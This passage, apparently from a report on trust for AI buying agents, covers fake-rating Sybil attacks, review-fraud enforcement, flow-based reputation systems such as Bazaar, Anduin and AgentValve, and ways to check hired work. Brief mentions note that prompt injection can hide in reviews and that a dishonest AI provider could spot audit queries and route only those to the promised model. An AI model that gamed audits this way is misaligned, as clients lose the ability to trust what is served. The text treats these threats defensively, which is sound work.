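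Xiong and colleagues also recommend using the median, which is the middle rating when they are sorted. One extreme value barely affects it, and an attacker needs about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones to control it. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, 1,553 zeros would be enough, and they would cost about $4.20 at the median fee on Base.

Bounded scales and medians limit the effect of each rating but not the number of ratings one person can submit. Counting each account only once helps a little against repeat ratings, such as those from one reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker then has to create more accounts, which is the problem Douceur described.

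### The shared-funder test

Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of accounts with one owner by tracing where the accounts' money came from. A new blockchain account usually needs some of the chain's currency to pay transaction fees, so they identified the first account to send currency to each reviewer. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put all three in one group. They also merged groups from different chains that shared an address.

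The test can flag honest reviewers who have never met. If two people buy currency from the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts, the exchange's account may be the first funder of both. An employer or an agent platform that sets up accounts for its users would create the same pattern. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, and the researchers describe no separate exclusion for those. The percentages of flagged reviewers could therefore be too high, perhaps by a lot.

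The test can also miss cheats who fund each account through a different exchange or who use a smart contract to fund them. Xiong and colleagues found a case of contract funding on Base when they examined the excluded accounts separately. One operator had funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. Those 800 ratings cost about $2 at the median fee.

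On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 feedback records, including 6,295 in a single day. People don't write reviews at that rate, and such behaviour is much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone, but it does not necessarily make the reviews fraudulent. Nearly three quarters of the group's scores were exactly 70, which is a strange choice for somebody trying to promote an agent. Where agents on that chain had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 9.1 points, while on Ethereum they raised it by 11. Some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated rating services or to people attacking rivals, but in either case 20 accounts under one operator's control should not count as 20 independent opinions.

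### Enforcement in the United States and Britain

Human review markets at least have regulators. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive, reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection, seller-controlled review sites presented as independent, suppressing bad reviews, and buying or selling fake followers. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

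For more than a year, the FTC did little with the rule beyond sending warning letters to ten companies, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). It brought a case against TruHeight in April 2026 and has since made that settlement final. The Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service in May. CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims* (2026) reports a much larger settlement with the fashion retailer in November. The allegations included suppressing negative reviews, according to Newsroom America's *SHEIN to Pay $100 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* (2026), but also covered late shipping, poor customer service and false claims about suppliers.

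The FTC has become more lenient towards the companies that make AI writing tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated reviews. It later reversed the ban, and Mondaq reports that the agency found the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

Britain has banned fake reviews outright since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began by checking more than 100 businesses that publish reviews and sending advice to 54 of them, and Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that 90 per cent of those made changes. In March 2026 the CMA opened its first formal fake-review cases under the new law, against Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. Each could lead to a penalty of up to 10 per cent of global turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. The CMA stressed at the time that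 it had not decided whether any of the five had broken the law. The cases were still open in October, when Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, promised an update in the coming months.

These cases may well discourage large companies with something to lose, but they offer little protection against a fake espresso shop that will vanish in three weeks. The FTC alleged that TruHeight's fake reviews stayed online until at least November 2024, and the agency took another 17 months to bring the case.

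### Checks on a rating page or registry

An agent can run most of the following checks with ordinary code. This is safer than giving a language model the whole page, because anyone who can post a review can put a prompt injection in it.

1. Find out who controls the page. The agent should ignore praise on the shop's own site, and check that a review site doesn't belong to one of the sellers it ranks.
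2. Find out what a reviewer had to do first. Opening an account is easy to fake, paying is harder, and receiving the goods is harder still. The FTC alleged that Sitejabber, a review company, gave its clients ratings collected before delivery, which they could present as the opinions of customers who had received their orders. A shop that ships nothing could earn excellent ratings that way for its quick checkout.
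3. Plot the ratings by date. The agent should look for bursts and calculate the score for the last month separately, because an old average can hide a shop that has just stopped delivering.
4. Keep the ratings for purchases of a similar kind and price.
5. Look at what else the reviewers have reviewed. If the same 30 people praise a coffee shop, a phone case and a brand of vitamins, they probably found all three in the same group.
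6. Read the worst reviews for details that the agent can check.
7. On a registry such as ERC-8004, keep one label and one scale, discard values outside it, and count each reviewer once. The agent should then treat reviewers with a shared funder as one unless the funder is a known exchange or platform, require proof of payment where possible, and take the median.

After filtering, the agent should count the remaining ratings before it calculates a score. If none remain, it should treat the counterparty as unrated, since an honest new agent may have received fake ratings it never asked for. If fake ratings counted against the counterparty, a rival could damage its reputation by praising it through obviously fake accounts.

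Suppose the agent applies these checks to the espresso shop's 300 reviews and finds that 240 appeared in one week from accounts with no other activity, and another 40 review $5 filters. Of the remaining 20, 17 describe machines that arrived last year. The other three were posted in the past two weeks by buyers who say they paid for a machine and received nothing. The agent should disregard the 4.8 stars, hold off on paying, and try to verify those three orders.

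## Ratings anchored in the agent's own dealings

After the agent discards the suspicious reviews, the espresso shop has 20 left, but a more careful fraudster could have made those look genuine too. The agent can't tell whether the people who wrote them exist. But suppose it knows a coffee roaster that has delivered every bag of beans the user has bought there over two years. If other customers of that roaster have bought machines from the espresso shop and received them, that is better evidence than praise from unknown accounts, because a fake customer would have had to spend real money at the roaster.

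The agent can therefore judge a shop by how much the parties it already knows trust that shop, directly or through others, instead of by the shop's overall score. Different buyers will get different ratings for the same shop. A fraudster can't invent the user's past purchases, however many fake reviewers they create.

### Why a universal score can't resist fake identities

A star average is the same for everyone who looks at it. It is also symmetric: it depends only on who rated or paid whom, so swapping the identities' names would change nothing. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric measure of reputation can resist Sybil identities. The idea of the proof is simple:

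1. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 identities, and the fraudster's shop ranks well below the best one.
2. The fraudster creates 1,000 new identities and gives them the same ratings and links as the originals, so that they form a replica of the whole marketplace.
3. The replica includes a copy of the best shop. Its pattern of links is identical to the original's, so a symmetric measure must give both the same score.
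4. The fraudster now owns a shop that ties for first place.

The only symmetric measure that resists this attack gives everybody the same score, which makes it useless. An attacker rarely needs a full replica, but even that can be cheap. At the median fee in the ERC-8004 study, copying all 122,798 feedback records on Base would cost about $330, plus the fees for registering the identities.

The attack fails against some measures that start from a chosen identity, such as the buyer's own account. The replica contains a copy of the buyer, but the real buyer's payments lead only to the original shops. Cheng and Friedman described a family of such measures, based on paths and flows, that resist Sybil identities under certain conditions.

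Their definition of resistance is fairly weak. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that it only stops a single fake identity from scoring higher than its owner could. A fraudster with 100 identities, each with a modest score, might still take far more in total than one identity could. Calculating ratings from a particular starting point isn't always enough either. Stannat and colleagues cite an attack that needs just one extra identity to work against a personalised version of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages.

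### EigenTrust

An early system with a starting point was EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed in 2003 to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. Each participant counts its good downloads from every other participant, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides these numbers by their total, so that everyone has the same amount of trust to hand out. The system combines the opinions by repeating one calculation until the scores settle:

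*t*(*k* + 1) = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ *t*(*k*) + *a* *p*

Here *t* is the list of everyone's scores, *C* is the table of who trusts whom, and *p* divides a fixed amount of trust among a few participants chosen in advance. The first term gives more weight to the opinions of participants with high scores. The second term, whose size depends on the constant *a*, keeps returning some trust to the chosen participants, so a group of cheats who praise only each other can't collect all of it.

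In simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files, even when up to 70 per cent of participants colluded. But Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted participant can belong to a group of cheats, and they leave open how best to choose the pre-trusted participants. The scores are also only relative. Two shops with equal scores might both be excellent or both be mediocre, so an agent can't use the scores to decide whether to risk $400.

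### Maximum flow

A different calculation, called maximum flow, gives an answer in dollars. It treats past dealings as pipes that can each carry a limited amount of trust, and finds the most trust that can flow from the buyer to the seller through all of them together. The following example adapts one from *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). The roaster and a water-filter shop are honest, and a fraudster controls everything beyond them.

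| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| User's agent | Roaster | $30 |
| User's agent | Filter shop | $15 |
| Roaster | Fake identity 1 | $10 |
| Filter shop | Fake identity 2 | $10 |
| Either fake identity | Fraudster's shop | $1,000 |

The agent can send $10 of trust through the roaster and $10 through the filter shop, so the maximum flow to the fraudster's shop is $20. The fraudster could add 10,000 identities and connect them all with $1,000 links, but every route from the agent would still cross one of the two $10 links. A set of links that separates buyer from seller in this way is called a cut. A standard theorem shows that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. If the agent's link to the filter shop were $4, the maximum flow would fall to $14.

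To raise the limit, the fraudster has to do more real business with honest parties. The method works without detecting which identities are fake.

### Bazaar

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applies maximum flow to online marketplaces. The system links two users when they complete a sale and sets the link's capacity to the total value of their successful sales. Before each new sale, the marketplace compares the price with the maximum flow between buyer and seller. If the flow is $20, it flags the sale of a $400 espresso machine as possible fraud. It can then block the sale, investigate, or require a third party to hold the payment.

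While the buyer waits for delivery, Bazaar holds capacity equal to the price along the routes it used. Positive feedback releases the capacity and adds a new direct link between buyer and seller. Neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, only releases it. Negative feedback permanently removes the held capacity. All of a fraudster's identities draw on the same links to honest users, so together they can't steal more than those links allow. The hold also stops a seller from using the same reputation for 50 sales before the first complaint arrives.

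Under Bazaar, the shop that built its record by selling 200 packets of filters at $5 would have $1,000 of capacity, so it could take payment for at most two $400 machines, instead of 50, before the marketplace began flagging its sales. Bazaar would protect buyers much less against the director who decided to close after two years of honest trading. If that shop had sold several hundred machines, it would have had more than enough capacity for the final $80,000.

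Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, which covered 8.9 million purchases by about 3.2 million users. Bazaar wrongly flagged 1.1 to 4.7 per cent of sales that had ended well, depending on the product category. They estimated that it would have flagged about £165,000 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36 per cent of the total. Some of those buyers probably had complaints other than fraud. Because the data covered only 90 days, the researchers left out users with fewer than five transactions. A real marketplace would have many such users, and Bazaar would flag their honest sales more often.

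### Anduin's payment routes

Bazaar relies on a marketplace operator that sees every sale. Payments made through x402 don't need one, because they appear on public blockchains. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to rate the services that AI agents buy. The paper is from Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. The data cover 66 million payments between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total. The median payment was one cent.

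Suppose an agent regularly pays a translation service and now needs a proofreader. Anduin finds other buyers that have paid the same service, which it calls co-users, and looks at which proofreaders they have paid. Each route runs from the buyer to a known provider, to a co-user, to a candidate.

Anduin has three ways to turn these routes into a rating. Suppose the agent has paid the translation service $4. One co-user has paid $8 to the translation service and $8 to a proofreader, and a second co-user has paid $1 to each.

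| Rating | How it counts the agent's $4 | Proofreader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict flow | Both co-users share it | 4 |
| Summed flow | Each co-user gets its own $4, and the second can use only $1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Amplified flow | Two co-users make a common pool of $8, which either can use | 8 |

The strict rating can never exceed what the agent has spent with its known providers. This makes it safe, but many candidates reach the ceiling and tie, so it is not very informative. In the other two ratings, agreement between several co-users can raise the score.

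### Prediction and attack cost

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who paid an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June. For each buyer, they used the previous 90 days of payments to rank the candidates, about 381 on average, and checked whether the provider the buyer chose came first. They also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to put a fake provider at the top of all 813 lists.

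| Ranking method | Correct provider ranked first | Cost of attack | Cost as share of the buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

The amplified rating reached 23.6 per cent when the researchers used the logarithm of the amounts paid, which reduces the effect of unusually large payments. That is much better than raw usage, but collaborative filtering, which counts the co-users that paid a candidate, predicts about as well. The amplified rating is harder to attack, however, because manipulating it costs 23 times as much. An attacker can reach the top ten by raw usage for only $848, and an agent may well consider ten candidates. Raw usage looks even safer than the amplified rating in the table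 because overtaking the most popular provider would take millions of payments.

Even $8,259 is not a strong deterrent. The 813 buyers spent $41,331 in 90 days, so an attacker who diverted more than a fifth of that would profit. Attacking one rich target is also much cheaper. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching the top of its list cost $291. An agent that makes large payments should therefore not rely on the 20 per cent figure, which is an average over the whole group.

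The version of the ratings in the table also counts blockchain fees towards a link's strength, and Ramji and colleagues assumed that an attacker pays $0.017 in fees for each payment. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that an interested party can produce x402 payments almost free, because the companies that process them cover the fees. If somebody else pays the fee, the attacker gets that part of the rating free. A version that counts only the payment itself, not the fee, avoids this, and its amplified rating predicts almost as well, at 22.5 per cent.

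The prediction test also measures popularity more than quality. It shows where buyers spent their money next, and some may have regretted the purchase. About half of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment, which could mean that the buyer needed the service once or that the service was bad. Repeat purchases are better evidence of quality. When the researchers counted the separate days on which a buyer paid a provider, the amplified rating ranked the correct provider first for 25.5 per cent of buyers. Faking purchases on separate days also takes time, and a fraudster may have less time than money.

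### A dishonest known provider

Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who spends *m* dollars with honest providers can't give its own provider a rating above *m*, however many identities it creates. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers that the buyer already knows. This is hard to guarantee in a market where agents buy from many unfamiliar services for a cent each, and the definitions of the three ratings show what happens when the assumption fails.

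Suppose the agent once paid $4 for a data feed, which worked, and the attacker owns the feed. The attacker creates 1,000 fake buyers, who each pay $4 to the feed and $4 to the attacker's new proofreading service. The money returns to the attacker, minus about $34 in fees. The summed and amplified ratings both rise to $4,000, because each fake buyer adds another $4. The strict rating stays at $4, because the fake buyers all share the agent's one payment.

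The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a service that was good for a year and has just begun to cheat. Such a service keeps the rating it earned.

An agent can reduce the first problem by counting only providers whose work it has repeatedly checked and paid for. It could also use the amplified rating to find candidates and the strict rating to limit how much it spends with them. An agent that has only made small purchases could then never justify a large one, but the limit would keep one bad provider from vouching for an unlimited amount.

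### AgentValve's reservations

A rating doesn't stop several agents, or one agent making several purchases, from relying on the same trust at once. AgentValve, published in October 2026, brings Bazaar's holds to open markets with no operator. A program on a blockchain controls the payments:

1. The buyer's software finds one or more routes to the seller with enough spare capacity for the payment. It can do this on an ordinary computer, since searching a whole network on a blockchain would be expensive.
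2. The blockchain program checks the routes. If they are valid, it pays the seller and reserves the capacity in a single step. If they aren't, it does neither.
3. The buyer leaves feedback, which releases or destroys the reserved capacity under the same rules as in Bazaar.

In the example with two $10 links, a payment of $15 to the fraudster would leave $5 of capacity, so the program would refuse a second payment of $10 to any of the fraudster's identities. But the seller receives the money immediately. A buyer who gets nothing can reduce the seller's capacity to cheat others, but AgentValve won't return the payment.

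Zhang and colleagues proved that the amount honest agents can lose at any moment is no more than the total capacity of their links into the dishonest group. In their tests, adding up to 10,000 fake identities didn't raise this limit. But the limit doesn't cap losses over time, because a seller can enlarge its links by serving some customers well. It can also reuse capacity. For example, if a buyer discovers a bad translation only after the feedback deadline, the program has already released the capacity and the seller can use it to cheat someone else. A longer deadline would help, but would also tie up honest sellers' capacity for longer.

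### Malicious buyers

Buyers can also abuse the feedback. A fraudster who wants to damage a marketplace or a rival in it first buys from honest sellers and leaves positive feedback, which creates links into the honest part of the network. The fraudster then makes payments along routes that pass through many honest agents and leaves negative feedback each time, which destroys capacity that other buyers needed.

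AgentValve limits the damage by capping the length of a route. If a route can have at most 10 links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest sellers can destroy at most $9 of capacity between honest agents. In tests on a network built from real Ethereum payments, the average damage peaked at $3.60 per dollar. But each dollar paid may cost the attacker much less than a dollar overall, because the attacker may receive useful services or a refund in return.

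An attacker can also avoid negative feedback altogether by reserving capacity, staying silent until the deadline, and then reserving the same capacity again. Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to make this harder but leave a solution to future work.

### Fees and refused payments

AgentValve costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum for the simplest payment, which crosses a single direct link. That is negligible when buying an espresso machine but at least four times the median x402 payment. A direct link means the two parties have dealt with each other before. The first payment to a stranger, when the agent most needs help, has to take a longer route. A single route of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56. Leaving feedback costs extra. A cheaper blockchain would reduce all these figures.

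A bigger problem at present is that AgentValve would refuse many honest payments. The network built from Ethereum payments had only 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. When Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each, AgentValve could carry only half, even with generous limits on the routes. For 44 of the payments, the network didn't have enough capacity whatever the limits. In a denser artificial network with 8,192 participants, all 100 payments went through. The method may therefore work well in a mature market, but agents would need another method until the market matures.

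### Newcomers and incumbents

An honest shop that opened last week has no links, so Bazaar flags its sales and Anduin gives it no rating. This is partly unavoidable when identities are easy to create. If the agent trusted newcomers, fraudsters would keep returning under new identities, which is called whitewashing. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that people are forced to distrust newcomers when pseudonyms are easy to replace, and that this is inefficient. Their alternative is to give everyone a free pseudonym that they can't replace, which faces the difficulties of proof of personhood.

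A newcomer to Bazaar can either leave a deposit with the marketplace or have existing users vouch for it. Those users lose some of their own capacity if the newcomer cheats. AgentValve instead sells a newcomer its first capacity for a nonrefundable fee. A shop that wanted to sell a $400 machine would pay $400, so it would gain nothing by stealing the first payment. An honest shop that made $60 on each machine would need seven sales to recover the fee. The capacity comes from identities called TrustRoots, which AgentValve assumes are honest and which somebody has to choose, as in EigenTrust.

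New buyers have a similar problem, because Anduin can't rate anything for an agent with no past payments, and most agents have very few. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day snapshot, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following month. The 813 buyers in the test were therefore unusually active, so the ratings may work less well for others. A new agent could start from an approved list or from its principal's earlier purchases. But Ramji and colleagues warn that ratings become less reliable when several agents with different tasks share one payment account.

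These methods also favour established sellers. A seller with many links gets more recommendations, which bring more payments and more links. The retailer that charges $440 for the espresso machine might keep its customers for this reason alone, even if the newcomer at $400 is just as reliable. An agent could correct for this by making small trial purchases from unrated sellers, which would also create the links that other buyers need.

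### Purchases the agent can't see

All these systems need records of who paid whom. On a public blockchain, anyone can read those records, including competitors who would like to know which suppliers a company's agent uses. Card payments are private, so an agent buying from the espresso shop's website could not calculate a maximum flow. A card network or a large marketplace could calculate it from its own records and tell the agent only whether the flow covers the price.

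Without that help, the agent can still apply the idea itself. For example, it could ask the user's coffee roaster whether the roaster has ever bought from the espresso shop. If the roaster says it bought a $50 grinder there and the grinder arrived, the agent has a reason to trust the shop with about $50.

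## Hiring people and other agents: testing the work

Hired work is less predictable than a product, because the worker produces it after the agent hires them and the quality varies from task to task. If a coffee roaster buys a good grinder from a shop, the next grinder of the same model will probably be much the same. But a translator who did well with a cookbook may still get a liability clause wrong.

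Suppose the user needs a 40-page contract translated into Spanish and will pay $30 a page, or $1,200 in total (invented figures). Freelancers and other companies' translation agents apply. Their letters, samples and service descriptions are all text, which language models write well. A signed credential may show which company is responsible for a translation agent, but not how well the agent translates.

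### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares written job applications from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to measure how much less informative they have become. The data are internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short letter and a price. The sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

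A language model graded the letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood its goal. Evidence of tailoring counted double, and a letter got no credit for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The site's click records also showed how long each worker took to apply after opening a post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

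| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's own AI writing tool) |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result if the hired worker's letter was one standard deviation better | About 5 percentage points | None detectable |
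| Letters that took longer to write | Better | Worse, if written with the site's AI tool |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored cover letter was evidence of effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to do the job well. Afterwards, effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer it from the letter. They still treated a better letter as worth $14.85, apparently because they had not fully adjusted. An agent may make the same mistake if its model was trained on older hiring advice.

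Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without cover letters to estimate who would lose work. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers with high costs lost the most, because they could no longer justify their prices. Employers as a group lost almost nothing, since lower pay nearly made up for weaker work. Nobody has observed these shifts in the real market, where employers still gave letters some weight.

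In the same model, visible characteristics such as reputation and country explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Ratings can still be useful, because the site's reputation score predicted five-star results even after ChatGPT's release, and the model infers "ability" partly from the effort workers put into their letters.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* adds that applicants' use of AI can reduce or increase an evaluator's mistakes, depending on whether it improves experts' applications more than other people's. In its experiments, more than 800 evaluators read job applications and start-up pitches. Columbia Business School reports that AI narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled applicants, and evaluators of AI-assisted material more often wanted references or background checks.

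### The Kai Gritun account

An AI agent can now build a record of finished work very quickly, which weakens the record's apparent advantage over a letter as evidence. Gooding's post for the security company Socket, *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, describes an agent called Kai Gritun. Its GitHub account was created in February 2026, and within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 95 repositories. Maintainers accepted several into major projects, including the build tool Nx. The GitHub profile did not disclose that Kai Gritun was an AI, but the agent said so when it emailed the maintainer of the database PouchDB to offer help. It proposed starting with small tasks to prove its quality.

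Maintainers accepted some of the changes, so the work was presumably real and useful. But very little can be inferred from the record about why the operator ran the agent. They might have been experimenting, advertising a service or building a reputation to misuse later.

People have misused good track records before. The operator of an account called Jia Tan spent about two years contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, gained the right to publish new versions, and added a backdoor in 2024. That attack took years, whereas an agent can build dozens of track records at once. An operator who can replace a good record in two weeks also loses little by ruining it.

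### Trial tasks and other checks

Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could use short exploratory contracts to learn about workers on the job. For the Spanish contract, the agent could choose two difficult pages, perhaps the liability clause and the price schedule, and pay each of the best candidates $60 to translate them. The trial should resemble the real job, because a translator can do well on an easy introduction and still mistranslate a penalty clause. The trial would take a day or two, and the agent would also have to pay somebody who can judge legal Spanish.

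A dishonest worker can pass the two-page trial by paying an expert $60 to translate it, then run the other 38 pages through a cheap model. The $60 is worth spending to win a $1,200 job. A successful trial therefore shows that the candidate can obtain two good pages, but not that all 40 will be good.

The agent can also hide checks with known answers in the job. If the user's lawyer has already approved Spanish versions of two similar pages, the agent can include the originals in the job and compare the worker's translations with the approved ones. This adds another $60 for pages the user doesn't need. The check can fail if workers recognise it, for example because the agent used the same pages last month or because the approved translation is on the web. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest AI provider could detect unusual test queries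 and send only those to the model it had promised. Checks should therefore look like ordinary work, and the agent should replace them often.

Where there is no known answer, a second worker can independently redo part of the job. Redoing ten pages of a translation would cost $300, and redoing all of it would double the bill. Two good translators will choose different words, so the agent should compare what the clauses mean. This check fails if both workers use the same model and repeat its mistakes, or if both accounts belong to one person. If the work is software, the agent can run the code in an isolated environment. This is often much cheaper, but malicious code may do nothing harmful until it leaves that environment.

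Checking references takes more time than money. The agent should find a past client's number independently and ask about a job of similar size and difficulty. A dishonest worker can offer an accomplice as a client, or a real client from when the worker was still honest.

The agent should also limit what a new worker can access. The translator needs the pages but not the user's whole document store, and may not need the parties' real names. A new programmer can propose changes without permission to publish them. These limits slow the work, because somebody has to prepare the files and review the results. A patient cheat can behave well until the limits are relaxed, as Jia Tan did, so the agent should widen access only as far as the next task requires.

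### Switching workers or models after the trial

A freelancer who passes a trial may hand the job to somebody cheaper, and an AI provider can switch models without changing its address or its key. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services selling access to well-known models. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The paper audited three of the services and found evidence consistent with false claims about which model some endpoints were running.

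Checks therefore have to continue after the trial. Suppose ten of the 40 translated pages are bad and the agent has an expert read five at random. The chance that all five are good is (30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) × (26/36), or about 22 per cent. Reading ten pages would reduce this to under 4 per cent but cost twice as much.

Substitution is harder to detect when the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit for this, which needs a copy of the promised model and so works only for models whose weights are public:

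1. The auditor sends the service ordinary requests and collects its responses.
2. The auditor's own copy of the model calculates how surprising each response is. The score is *z* = (*surprise* − *expected surprise*) / *standard deviation*, so a typical response scores near zero.
3. Honest providers choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. These choices tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero.
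4. The auditor counts the responses that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 test requests, the audit caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16, and the audit also needed a few minutes on a graphics processor. Another audit, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged 78 per cent of model substitutions and 8 per cent of small, honest temperature changes.

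### Why three checks may be worth little more than one

Suppose a bad worker has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one check. If the checks are independent, meaning that passing one makes a bad worker no more likely to pass the next, 2.7 per cent of bad workers will pass all three of three checks (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

Now suppose that 20 out of every 100 bad workers pay an expert to do anything that looks like a test, and so pass every time. The other 80 each have a 12.5 per cent chance of passing a check, so on average ten of them pass it. Each check on its own still lets through 30 in 100, but all three together let through 20 + 80 × 0.125³, or about 20, instead of the fewer than three who would pass if the checks were independent. Adding more checks of the same kind could never bring the number below 20.

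One of the substitutes in the API-TAIL tests was an older version of the promised Qwen model. When an outside provider ran the older version, the audit caught it 69 per cent of the time with 200 requests and 93 per cent with 400. When the model's developer ran it on its own platform, the audit caught it 0 per cent of the time with either number of requests, because something about how the platform ran the model hid it from this test.

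Extra checks also turn away good workers. If honest translators each have a 95 per cent chance of passing each of three independent checks, only about 86 per cent will pass all three. The agent should add a check only if it could catch a cheat who passed the others. A second trial page would do little to stop a worker who hires an expert for trials. Reading random passages of the finished contract might catch that worker, as might asking a past client who remembers that the quality fell after the first week.

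### Job escrow with an evaluator

The agent can also withhold payment until somebody has judged the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a way to do this on Ethereum, where a program holds the money. Their standard, still a draft in late November 2026, works as follows:

1. The client creates a job with a description and a deadline, and names an evaluator. The client and the provider agree on a price.
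2. The client pays the price into the program and can no longer withdraw it at will.
3. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash of the file.
4. The evaluator alone decides. Approval pays the provider, and rejection refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

The evaluator's decision can't be appealed, so the arrangement is only as reliable as the evaluator. The client may act as its own evaluator, and can then take a good translation and refuse to pay. An outside evaluator might secretly work for the provider and approve 40 pages of nonsense. In a discussion of *ERC-8183*, developers describe two defences for their own version. Evaluators put up a stake, and the system assigns them partly at random so that a client can't choose a friend.

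The draft's sample code pays the evaluator a fee only for approving work, which rewards leniency. Participants in the *ERC-8183* discussion favour charging for rejections too. The written standard requires payment to fail if the price differs from the one the client expects, but the sample code omits this check and lets only the provider set the price. A provider could raise the price just before the client pays, so the client should authorise the program to take no more than the agreed amount.

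An approval may also not show that the work was good. In one job on a test network, the evaluator gave the provider a D grade with "insufficient" confidence because the provider's account had no history. It then approved the job, reasoning that missing history was not evidence of bad work. That is fair to a newcomer, but the evaluator had scored the account's past behaviour rather than the work. If completed jobs become positive reputation signals, as Crapis and colleagues recommend, a later client could mistake this approval for praise of the work.

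*Accidentally built ERC-8183*, by an operator of a job market for AI agents, describes the evaluator as the hardest part to design. The operator ended up with three kinds of evaluator: fixed rules, an AI coordinator, and a fallback that needs several people's signatures. The operator also found that an open market without an entry filter quickly filled with low-effort work.

### Re-execution, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

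A participant in another *ERC-8183* discussion points out that the standard gives evaluators no set way to check what an agent computed. There are three technical approaches to checking this, all of which suit computations better than human work.

Re-execution means running the same program on the same input and comparing the outputs. It takes about as much computation as the original run and works best when the program always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so audits such as API-TAIL compare statistical patterns.

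Trusted hardware runs a program in a protected part of a chip, and the chip signs a statement identifying the program. The client can check the signature instead of repeating the work, but has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. The provider also needs suitable hardware.

A cryptographic proof of computation shows that a specific program produced a given output from a given input. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing private details such as a model's weights. Checking the proof can be quick, and an ERC-8183 evaluator can be a program that only checks proofs. Producing the proof usually takes far more computing than the task itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models. CryptoSlate, a trade publication, lists trusted hardware and proofs among the possible solutions, but says that none is yet a settled standard for commerce between agents.

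Even a perfect proof would not show that the Spanish contract is correct, so someone who reads legal Spanish still has to check it.

### Payments too small to evaluate

These checks can make sense for a $1,200 contract, but not for each individual x402 payment, which is typically one cent. Ramji and colleagues note that evaluators' fees and minimum job sizes far exceed such payments. Their example of a minimum, $1, comes from one test version of ERC-8183, not from the standard.

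Its developers wanted a minimum because evaluators earned too little on small jobs. They charged 0.5 per cent of the price and gave the evaluator four fifths of that, which would be two cents on a $5 job and $0.00004 on a one-cent job. Recording the decision on the blockchain cost one to five cents, not counting the cost of examining the work. The developers later switched to a fixed fee per evaluation, capped at the price of the job. On a one-cent job, even a one-cent fee would take the whole payment.

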